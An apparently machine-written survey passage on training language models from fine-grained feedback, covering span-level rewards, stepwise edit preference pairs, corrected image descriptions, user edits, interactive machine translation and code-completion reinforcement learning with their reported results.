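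Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks and compared them with models trained using PPO with one score per response. They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, and code by the average share of programs that pass the tests on four benchmarks. For general requests, they used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers.

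| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% passed) | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with one score | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without the reasoning step | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad did best on all three tasks. Without the reasoning step, however, it did worse than ordinary PPO on code and general requests, so rewards for parts of a text help only if the marks are good. For code, GPT-4o had an advantage because its prompt included the test results and error messages.

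More marks didn't help either. When GPT-4o labelled about 70% of the tokens in summaries instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L was 0.196, nearly the same as before reinforcement learning (0.195). Many of the extra labels were on function words. The researchers also gave more weight to the first tokens of each phrase, on the theory that errors start there, but this lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.253. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to attribute most of the error in "disguise" to "dis", but the error in an eight-word phrase is often not in its first word.

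Text2Grad's rewards are more detailed than those of its PPO baseline, but for summaries and general requests they also come from a different source. The PPO reward model was trained on the datasets' existing preferences, while Text2Grad's was trained on GPT-4o's critiques. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o's knowledge. PPO with a reward model trained on single scores from GPT-4o would have been a better baseline.

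### Whether people still need to place the marks

Wang and colleagues tested this on the summaries, because that dataset also includes human feedback. Converting the human feedback into rewards for spans gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, compared with 0.291 for GPT-4o's marks. The difference is too small to show that GPT-4o is better, but its marks were evidently good enough to replace human ones here. GPT-4o's marks cost about $0.0016 per summary. Wu and colleagues paid workers about 1,000 times as much per question, though for a different and longer task.

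The result with human feedback also weakens the objection that Text2Grad merely copies GPT-4o's knowledge. Rewards from human feedback beat ordinary PPO by nearly as much as rewards from GPT-4o's feedback did, so the detail in the rewards probably helped.

A second check is less convincing. Three people judged the reward model's critiques and marks on 100 examples from each dataset, and accepted 94% for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for general requests. But people who review marks tend to accept the ones they are shown, as Riley and colleagues found when translators left false errors in place. Reviewers who only have to approve marks may also not notice missing ones, and the reward model missed many of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as negative. It found 71% of them in code, but only 43% in summaries and 22% in answers to general requests, where fewer than half of the tokens it marked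 as negative matched GPT-4o's marks.

These results suggest that people don't need to mark every training example when a language model can judge the text reliably. Summaries are an easy case because the model can check them against the original post. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could replace an expert who notices a subtle legal error, or a user who dislikes an answer for personal reasons.

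Human labels still matter for coding agents, where the person giving the task often knows best whether the agent did what she wanted. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used sessions in which human annotators had labelled each agent response as positive, neutral or negative. Each response is much longer than a phrase but is still only part of a session. The training method, Span-KTO, raises the probability of positive responses and lowers that of negative ones, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Neutral responses get ordinary next-token training.

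A model trained in the ordinary way on the sessions, without the labels, solved 54.2% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, while one trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. The Qwen Team didn't report a test with shuffled labels, so the new training objective, rather than the labels, may account for some of this gain.

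They also tried ordinary training with less weight on negative responses. Leaving these out lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%. A response that annoyed the user can evidently still contain useful code. Halving their weight gave the lowest score, 35.1%, so some of these differences may be noise.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight phrases they like and dislike in ordinary answers, but no reward model is trained on the marks. The language model rewrites the answer to address the marks, and the versions before and after serve as preference pairs for training.

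## Marked and edited passages as pairs of worse and better text

The two answers in an ordinary preference pair come from separate attempts, so they differ in many ways unrelated to why one is better. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, uses marks to produce pairs of an answer and its revision, which differ mainly in what the reviser changed.

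The model receives its own answer, the source document, one annotator's marks with her reasons, and an instruction to fix one disliked span per step, from left to right. At each step it writes out the whole answer again. If a step changes several places at once, a program discards the sequence and the model starts over. (An appendix describes the numbering of the marks as randomized and tells the model to follow the numbers, so the order may not always have been left to right.)

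Suppose an annotator marks "Henri" as factually wrong and the end of the second sentence as adding nothing useful:

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Henri. She was a very great and important scientist. |
| 1 | Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre. She was a very great and important scientist. |
| 2 | Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre. She won two Nobel Prizes. |

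This gives two preference pairs, with version 1 better than version 0 and version 2 better than version 1. DPO would train on each pair with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse})\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under the frozen starting model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. In the first pair, every word up to "husband" has the same prefix in both versions, so its contributions to the two scores cancel exactly. The remaining difference comes mostly from "Pierre" versus "Henri" after the same prefix. The 2020 proposal called for this comparison when a user replaces a bad token. The second sentence doesn't quite cancel, because it follows "Pierre" in one version and "Henri" in the other.

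Pairing version 2 directly with version 0 would cover both complaints, but the model could almost stop learning from that pair after learning only one of the corrections. Their score gap is the sum of the gaps in the two separate pairs. Suppose the model has learned to prefer "Pierre" by 4 points and has learned nothing about the second sentence. The loss on the combined pair is then only about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing more from it. The separate pair for the second sentence still has a loss of 0.69, so the model keeps learning from it.

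### What the annotators marked

GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, including a request for a staff training program based on a restaurant review. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered each question twice. In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words why they liked or disliked the spans they marked. CH-Wang and colleagues turned these explanations into checklists of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then marked spans in pairs of answers, ticked reasons from the checklists and chose the better answer.

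The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked spans. Marking and comparing a pair of responses took 455 seconds on average, while comparing alone took 419. An average pair received about 10 highlights and 40 ticked reasons, too many to add in the extra 36 seconds. Marking must have replaced some of the time annotators otherwise spend deciding which response is better, and it may also have replaced some careful reading.

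All four annotators worked on a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two people) of 0.47, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators actively disagreed. The instructions didn't ask for every fault, so an annotator may have skipped one that she would have accepted as reasonable if shown it. She may also have marked the same fault with slightly different boundaries or reasons.

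A rough check against the published counts suggests that boundaries and reasons probably explain more of the disagreement between annotators than omissions do. The 1,448 highlights contain about 115,000 words, or 79 words each and 415 per response. Two people who highlight passages of that length will rarely start and stop at the same words, so exact matching would show little agreement even if they objected to the same things. With so much text highlighted, they are less likely to have mostly skipped each other's passages. One annotator also can't often have liked what another disliked, because disliked spans outnumber liked ones by nine to one.

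A direct test would be to show annotators each other's marks and ask whether they accept them. Riley and colleagues did this with translators, who kept most of a colleague's error marks but also kept some false ones that had been planted. This result somewhat supports the explanation, but a mistranslation is a more objective fault than a paragraph that "feels generic". CH-Wang and colleagues don't report such a test or an agreement figure for overlapping spans.

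The highlights are also long, so this is feedback on passages more than on tokens. A 79-word highlight doesn't show which word is the problem, so the rewriting model depends heavily on the reasons.

### Which pairs worked best

Human raters and a GPT-4-based automatic judge compared the trained models' answers to new questions. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it 64% of the time.

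| Training | Elo, human raters | Elo, automatic judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of barely more than half to about 81%. The interval is wide because there were only 263 human comparisons among the seven models, about a dozen for each pair of models.

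The human ratings also support the lead of stepwise edits over the untrained model and over imitation. They don't support a difference between stepwise edits and full rewrites, since the interval for that 22-point gap includes zero. CH-Wang and colleagues published intervals only for comparisons with the top model, so the 147-point gap between full rewrites and ordinary pairs has none. With the automatic judge, that gap is 241 points, and the intervals for the two models are far apart.

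Using 277 stepwise pairs instead of 1,303 lowered the human rating by only 14 points. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that marking a single span per response could work well, which would save annotators a lot of effort. Always using the first edit, however, scored clearly below the top model according to the automatic judge, presumably because edits from different parts of an answer are more varied.

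The right comparison for the extra 9% of annotation time is the rise from 1465 to 1634, because the model that scored 1612 also learned from the marks. A footnote instead compares the extra time with the much smaller rise from 1612 to 1634.

This comparison with ordinary pairs isn't entirely fair, because only the models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the final rewrites. Imitation alone hardly changed the ratings, so the extra step may not matter much. But imitation could still have prepared those models to learn more from the pairs that followed. Starting every model from the same point would have ruled this out.

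A more serious gap is that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on rewrites made without human marks. Llama had the question and the source document, so it might have improved its answers just because it was asked to. In Ki and Carpuat's translation experiments, simply asking for an improvement worked about as well as marking the error in the prompt. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried using a language model to supply the marks. Their results do show that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from its own rewrites, without a stronger model writing them.

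### Training on nearly identical texts

CH-Wang and colleagues have doubts about their own pairs because nobody checks that each editing step improves the answer. If an annotator wants a casual answer made formal, for example, the first edit leaves one formal sentence among casual ones, and the result may be worse than the original. The researchers also found that DPO could degenerate catastrophically on the stepwise pairs, so they tried several losses. APO-down, which suits pairs of similar texts, did best on every kind of edited pair.

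Part of the problem is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better version by 3 and that of the worse version by 7. The gap has widened by 4 and the loss has fallen, but the model is now about 20 times less likely to write the better version. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than both. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The risk is greater when the two versions are nearly identical, because a change to the model that makes one less likely usually does the same to the other.

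*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage in models that hold therapeutic conversations with autistic children. In this therapy, the adult shouldn't praise a wrong answer or follow the child off the topic. Here, a model is called sycophantic when it does either. GPT-4.1 made each pair by rewriting a sycophantic reply into a good one, or a good reply into a sycophantic one, with as few changes as possible. A specialist removed about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a human expert judging sycophancy.

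| Training | Replies without sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Repeated four-part sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 57.1% | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| DPO | 87.9% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| TD-DPO | 92.9% | 7.8 | 0.3% |

DPO taught the model to avoid most sycophancy, but it also made the replies longer and more repetitive. The model became less likely to stop at the end of a good reply. DPO and TD-DPO changed the probabilities of the edited words by about the same amount, but DPO moved the probabilities of words shared by both versions of a reply further from the starting model's.

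TD-DPO changes the weights only in the worse version, where an edited token counts double and a shared token counts half. Lai and colleagues explain this as a way to suppress noise from the shared text, but the algebra suggests that it also adds a small amount of ordinary next-token training on that text. Under DPO, a word before the first edit counts +1 in the better version and −1 in the worse one, so it cancels. Under TD-DPO, it counts +1 and −0.5, so training makes the word more likely. This may keep the model stable. It would also explain why using the same weights in both versions worked less well in the paper's tests, since the shared opening then cancels again.

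The researchers also made pairs without asking GPT-4.1 to keep the changes small. All five training methods they compared did worse with these pairs, but only by 2 to 8 of the 182 test cases. Even the "minimal" edits weren't very small. The replies were about 15 Chinese characters long, and the two versions in a training pair were on average just 37% similar by edit distance.

### People who write the correction themselves

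Asking people to edit the text directly removes the risk that a model misunderstands their marks. CH-Wang and colleagues object that editing is demanding and hard to scale, and correcting did take five times as long as marking in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study. Correcting is easier when annotators can see the right answer, as they could in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), where they corrected descriptions of photographs.

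The model, Muffin, often described things that weren't in the picture. Annotators corrected the false segments in about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Each original response and its corrected version then formed a preference pair.

Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected tokens more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a response with

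$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}$$

where $n$ counts the tokens of each kind and $\gamma$ is 5. If 8 tokens in a 64-token response are corrections, they make up an eighth of the total weight under DPO and about 42% here. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores.

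Human annotators checked 146 responses for false statements about an image:

| Training | Responses with a false statement |
| --- | --- |
| Original Muffin | 74.7% |
| Questions and answers about images | 65.1% |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| The same, plus corrections with extra weight | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from training on an existing set of human-written answers to questions about images, and the other half came from the corrections. The extra weight on corrected tokens made a difference of only 3 responses out of 146, so the evidence that it helps is weak. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only false statements about objects. For all kinds of false statement, the relative reduction was about 26%.

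Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 rankings of whole responses from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrected responses reduced false statements as much as those 2,200 rankings did. However, the rankings presumably covered a different model's responses, which would make them less useful for fixing Muffin's mistakes.

In another test, the model learned from 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with false statements was 75.3%, slightly above the original rate. The researchers suggest that it had learned to describe details it couldn't recognize. A corrected version of the model's own response avoids this because it contains little more detail than the model already provides.

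Edits can also improve qualities that are harder to define than factual accuracy. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and nonfiction that experts had edited. The models learned to prefer the edited version, to predict quality scores from 1 to 10, or both. The best model reached 74% accuracy on 4,729 human judgements of writing quality, while most general-purpose language models did barely better than guessing. About a quarter of those judgements came from the same collection as the training paragraphs, which probably raised its accuracy.

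Nine experienced writers then compared revisions of AI drafts and agreed with the reward model's choice 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. The reward model scores whole paragraphs, so it can score a revision higher for its rhythm or coherence even if no single token in the draft was wrong. But it doesn't preserve the editor's record of where the problems were. Chakrabarty and colleagues used that record separately to train a model that finds weak spans and rewrites them.

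### Turning edits into rewards for tokens

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tries to locate each fault from the edit. In its example, a model lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. An editor replaces iron with aluminum, then has to rewrite a later sentence about iron.

According to the abstract, the researchers asked annotators to make these edits. In the experiments, however, Claude-2 made them, with instructions to keep most of each response unchanged. The results are therefore evidence about edits as training data, but not about what human editors would have contributed.

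The reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$, and the score of a response is the average over its $T$ tokens. Training pushes the edited version's average above the original's, as in an ordinary reward model. If the unchanged tokens have the same rewards in both versions and the versions are equally long, those tokens cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r_t^{\text{better}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r_t^{\text{worse}}\Big)$$

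The loss raises the rewards for the new tokens and lowers them for the tokens they replaced. Reinforcement learning can then reward or penalize each token as the model writes it.

The assumption of equal length often fails. One published example grows from 89 words to 138 because Claude-2 added explanations to a correct answer. The unchanged words then no longer cancel, and the reward model may learn that longer answers are better.

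Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary preferences, one reward per response | 46.5% |
| Edited responses, one reward per response | 51.2% |
| Edited responses, one reward per token | 51.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the edited data apparently helped, but the extra 0.4 points from token rewards could easily be chance. Token rewards did halve reinforcement learning time, from four hours to two. A Claude model both edited the training data and judged the results, which may have favoured the edited data.

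The reward model also identified the better response 85.2% of the time after training on edits, compared with 58.2% after training on the original preferences. The paper doesn't specify whether both models were tested on the same pairs. Recognizing a response that Claude-2 has edited could be much easier than choosing the better of two independent responses.

### Edits that users make anyway

People often edit a language model's drafts because they need the result, so the corrections cost a developer almost nothing to collect. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use them. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited draft, treat the original and edited drafts as a preference pair, or use reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing.

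Their analysis shows that imitation suits users who fix every fault, because the resulting text is worth imitating. If a user fixes only the most annoying fault, a model that imitates the edited text also learns the faults that remain. Preference pairs suit these users better because they require only that the edit be an improvement.

Misra and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model playing the user. A thorough user applied every preference on a hidden list to each draft, and a partial user applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit the trained models' new drafts, measured as word edits divided by draft length, so lower is better.

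| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO helped with emails, but with thorough edits it made summaries worse than they were without training. Its models again tended to repeat themselves, even though Misra and colleagues had tried a range of settings, and the team had to cut off the repeated text before scoring. Combining the imitation and DPO losses gave by far the best summaries but didn't stop the repetition. With partial edits to emails, the combination did worse than DPO alone.

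Since no method was best in every column, they also used a program that tried all the trained models on new requests and gradually shifted towards the one whose drafts needed the least editing. It fell short of the best method in any column by at most 0.159, almost the same as the combined loss's 0.161.

An edit that repairs a text well isn't always good training material. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* by Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), a coding agent revised 200 generated websites in response to four kinds of criticism. One kind came from 24 people who used the sites and wrote down what bothered them. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the other three by watching recordings of those people, using the sites itself, or only reading the code. The researchers then worked each revision back into the record of how the agent had built the site and trained the agent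 to imitate the result.

Criticism based on reading the code led to the best repairs. These raised the share of tasks that an automated user could complete from 81% to 86% on sites built by one model, Inkling, and from 94% to 97% on sites built by a Qwen model. But training on these repairs lowered the share on new sites from 79% to 72% for Inkling and barely changed it for Qwen. Training on repairs based on the recordings raised it from 79% to 85% for Inkling and from 84% to 91% for Qwen.

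Human raters also gave the highest scores to the models trained from recordings, but the confidence intervals overlap. The people's own written criticism lowered Inkling's task completion to 76% but raised Qwen's to 86%. Li and colleagues trained the models only by imitation, so they didn't test whether the original and revised sites would have been more useful as preference pairs.

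## Systems that continue from the user's last accepted word

Users can also correct a text while the model is still writing it. Interactive translation is an early form of this. The system proposes a continuation, the translator accepts as much of it as she likes and fixes the next word, and the system writes a new continuation from the corrected prefix.

Foster, Isabelle and Plamondon (1996) argued for this design and developed it in a journal article the following year. Earlier interactive systems had required the user to resolve ambiguities in the source text. Foster and colleagues thought a program would serve skilled translators better if it worked with them on the translation itself. Their first version completed the word the translator was typing, and its successor, TransType2, completed whole sentences.

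### One sentence in three rounds

Casacuberta, Civera and colleagues (2009) illustrate TransType2 with an instruction from a manual, "Click OK to close the print dialog", which the system translates into Spanish. The first draft leaves out the OK button. The table shows their example up to and including the correction of this omission, then adds an invented correction in which the translator prefers "cuadro de diálogo" (dialog box) to "diálogo".

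| Round | System's proposal | Translator's response | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Haga clic para cerrar el diálogo de impresión | Accepts "Haga clic", types "en" | 1 click, 2 letters |
| 2 | ACEPTAR para cerrar el diálogo de impresión | Accepts as far as "el", types "cuadro" | 1 click, 6 letters |
| 3 | de diálogo de impresión | Accepts everything | 1 key |

The translator needs 11 actions for a 66-character sentence, a ratio of 17%. If she corrected the first draft by hand, she would type 21 characters and click twice. The difference comes mostly from the word "ACEPTAR", which the system supplies as soon as the prefix ends in "en".

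Formally, the system looks for the most probable ending $t_s$ given the source sentence $s$ and the accepted prefix $t_p$:

$$\hat{t}_s = \arg\max_{t_s} \Pr(t_s \mid s, t_p)$$

TransType2 continued from the translator's prefix using a graph of likely translations, keeping only the paths that began with that prefix. If the translator typed something that wasn't in the graph, the software had to look for the nearest match. A neural model doesn't need this step, because it can compute next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one it would never have generated.

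*Neural Interactive Translation Prediction* (Knowles and Koehn, 2016) compared neural and graph-based systems of equal translation quality. The neural system predicted the next word correctly 61.6% of the time and the graph-based one 43.3%, mainly because the neural system recovered better from errors. A program simulated the user, accepting a prediction only if it matched the next word of a reference translation and supplying that word otherwise.

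When the translator types "en", a system that works strictly from left to right may rewrite the ending of the sentence, even if she liked it. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2018) describes two earlier designs, by Marie and Max and by Domingo and colleagues, that let the translator mark good segments anywhere in the sentence. She could keep "para cerrar el" and have the system fill in the gap before it. Both designs reduced effort in simulations. But the model's probabilities depend only on the words to the left, so the software has to search for a translation that also contains the later segments, which is harder than continuing a prefix.

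### Keystrokes saved and time saved

TransType2 did very well in simulations. Casacuberta and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 sentences from Xerox printer and photocopier manuals and tested it on another 1,000, with a program standing in for the user and typing whatever was needed to reach the reference translation. Between English and Spanish, the program needed only 20% to 25% as many keystrokes as the reference had characters. For French and German, the figure was about 45%.

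Six professional translators then used the system in five rounds of trials over 18 months. In the last three rounds, they worked with it for ten consecutive half-days and, for comparison, translated a chapter in the same editor without suggestions. In the fourth round, they worked almost 30% faster with the system. The fifth round showed no comparable gain, which Casacuberta and colleagues attributed to an unusually easy chapter in the session without suggestions. That is plausible, but if the baseline depends that much on one chapter, it could also have exaggerated the fourth round's gain.

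Working 30% faster reduces the time per page by about 23%, far less than the 75% to 80% reduction in typing estimated in the simulation for Spanish. The simulated user started with the target translation and compared each proposal with it instantly. A translator has to read each proposal and decide whether it's right, and she sometimes changes her mind about what to write. Every correction also produces a new proposal for her to read.

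The translators' main complaint was that the system didn't learn from their revisions. It used a correction to finish the current sentence but could make the same mistake in the next one. Translators still reported this problem in *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (Moslem, 2024), and most of the systems they used offered neither interaction nor adaptation in real time.

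### Asking when the next word is uncertain

Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler tried to solve this with a system that trains while it translates. To save effort, it requests feedback mainly when the model's probabilities are spread over many words. The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.33 if one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and 1.39 if four words are equally likely.

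The 2018 system averages the entropy over all the words it has written so far in the sentence. It requests feedback when this average $\bar{H}$ exceeds its own running average $\gamma$ by a chosen margin $\epsilon$, or when the sentence is finished:

$$\bar{H} - \gamma \geq \epsilon\, \gamma$$

With $\epsilon = 0.75$ and a running average of 0.4, for example, the rule triggers a request at 0.7. The running average starts at zero, so the rule always triggers a request after the first word, even if the model is nearly certain of it.

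The user doesn't correct anything but rates the partial translation from 0 to 1. If the rating is at least 0.8, the system keeps the prefix and continues from it. Otherwise it samples again. As in PPO, a second model (the critic) learns to predict the ratings. It estimates each word's advantage $A$ over the average choice at that point. The translation model then moves in the direction

$$\sum_t A(y_t)\, \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

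which raises the probability of words with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. This is still credit assignment by estimate, because the user has rated a whole prefix and the critic divides the credit among its words. But it updates both models after every rating, and each rating covers less text than a verdict on a complete sentence.

Lam and colleagues trained a French–English model on 1.35 million sentences of European Parliament proceedings, then adapted it to news commentary in one pass through about 9,000 sentences. A program rated the translations by their character overlap with the reference cut to the same length. BLEU rose from 24.77 to 25.32 with one rating per finished sentence, and to 26.95 with about five ratings per sentence.

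The system with partial ratings received about five times as many ratings and made more updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rating shorter stretches of text. But the number of requests mattered surprisingly little. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.75 reduced them from 15.9 to 4.9 per sentence and lowered the validation score by only 0.47 BLEU points. Lam and colleagues didn't test a system that made five requests at random places, so something other than uncertainty may explain why those five were so useful.

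### Keep, delete or substitute

The next system, from *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (Lam, Schamoni and Riezler, 2019), had users judge individual words instead of rating prefixes. It paused at a word if the word's entropy was above 1 and at least 50% higher than the previous word's. The user then saw the partial translation and judged the uncertain words in it. In one version she could only keep or delete each word, and in the other she could also type a replacement.

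The system uses each reply twice. The reply constrains the next attempt, so a deleted word can't return to the same position and a kept or substituted one has to appear there. It also supplies a reward for training:

| Word | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Kept, or typed by the user | 0.5 |
| Deleted | −0.1 |
| No feedback | about 0.1 |

The update multiplies each word's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. This is close to the second interface in the 2020 proposal, with one-step reinforcement learning. It uses the signed loss but gives a deletion only a fifth of the weight of a kept word. Using fresh replies avoids the problem with stored marks.

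The simulated user kept a word if the reference had the same word in the same position. The system again trained in one pass over about 18,400 French or 18,900 German news commentary sentences, which it translated into English. The reference sentences averaged nearly 23 words.

| Training | French–English BLEU | German–English BLEU | Replies per sentence (French / German) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
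| None on news | 24.70 | 22.66 | – |
| Keep and delete | 28.16 | 25.28 | 13.7 / 13.1 |
| Keep, delete and substitute | 28.52 | 26.91 | 7.4 / 7.7 |
| Full reference translations | 29.10 | 27.40 | – |

For French, clicks alone produced most of the improvement that training on full references did, and for German a little over half. Substitution did better with fewer replies, but its replies contain much more information and take more work. For French, 5.6 of the 7.4 replies per sentence were words that a real user would have to think of and type. At five letters a word, substitution takes about 30 actions per sentence, compared with 13.7 clicks for the click-only version, which looks more laborious in the table.

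The simulation also rejected acceptable wording. In one German example, the system correctly wrote that the heart of the problem was "not the overall amount" of oil, but the program deleted "amount" because the reference had "quantity". The system then tried "volume" and finally "supply", both worse. Lam and colleagues suggest that the update for "amount" had also lowered the probability of words with similar meanings, including "quantity". In another example, the program deleted "to hate their" only because the words were in different positions in the reference.

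A real translator would have kept "amount", so these results may underestimate how well the method would work with people. But she would be slower and less consistent than the program. Both papers left tests with human users to future work.

### What an accepted word shows

When the translator replaced "para" with "en", she supplied a bad word and a good one for the same prefix, as the 2020 proposal called for. But her correction gives little information about the rest of the rejected suggestion. The words "para cerrar el" disappeared when she typed "en", then came back one word later and stayed in the final sentence. A training method that counted everything from the correction onward as bad would have penalized three words she wanted.

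Acceptance is weaker evidence than correction because whether a translator accepts a word depends partly on how much trouble it is to replace. In the example, changing "diálogo" to "cuadro de diálogo" took a click and six letters, and a translator in a hurry would probably have left it as it was.

The user also judges only the suggestions she sees. If she would have preferred the model's second choice, accepting the first doesn't record that. Machine learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns what one slot machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Offering several suggestions helps. TransType2 could show alternatives in a pop-up menu, and Moslem generated more varied ones by sampling at random from the model's most probable words. Translators in her survey said that alternatives could inspire them, save typing and reduce the need to look things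 up.

That is good for the translator, but it makes her choices harder to use as training data. If a suggestion gives her an idea, her acceptance partly reflects the suggestion's influence rather than a preference she already had.

Kreutzer and colleagues found an example of such influence in their study of people correcting finished translations. The English sentence was "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today." In the reference translation, "today" describes the ocean, but the machine translation attached it to "look." The corrector rewrote much of the sentence but kept the machine's reading, producing a German sentence about studying the oceans' chemistry *daily*. The corrector had less context than the reference translator, which may partly explain the error. Still, if someone can keep a misreading while rewriting much of a sentence, a user who only presses a key to accept a suggestion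 can surely do so too.

### Code editors that train on the Tab key

Programmers now give this kind of feedback on a far larger scale than in any translation study. As a programmer types, the editor shows a suggestion in grey, and she presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, and notes that researchers still don't understand well how accepted suggestions differ from rejected ones.

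Even deciding what counts as a rejection involves some guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of such a system, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion therefore counts as rejected even if the programmer is still checking it after 10 seconds or has been interrupted by a phone call.

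The fullest account of training on these signals comes from the company behind the Cursor editor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that its completion model handles over 400 million requests a day and that showing nothing is often the right choice, because the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

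$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. The developers choose that threshold, and the model never receives an explicit estimate of $p$. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

This method needs fresh data because its update formula assumes the suggestions came from the current model. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains on them, repeating the cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. Most developers instead train on a fixed dataset and release a new model every few months.

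Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept 30, leaving 21 fewer to dismiss. That is a benefit, but it comes from leaving out bad suggestions and doesn't show that the model found more good ones.

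GitHub's figures for a similar Copilot feature, which predicts the programmer's next edit, show the same pattern. The last column is again the product of the first two changes, assuming both are relative to the previous version.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
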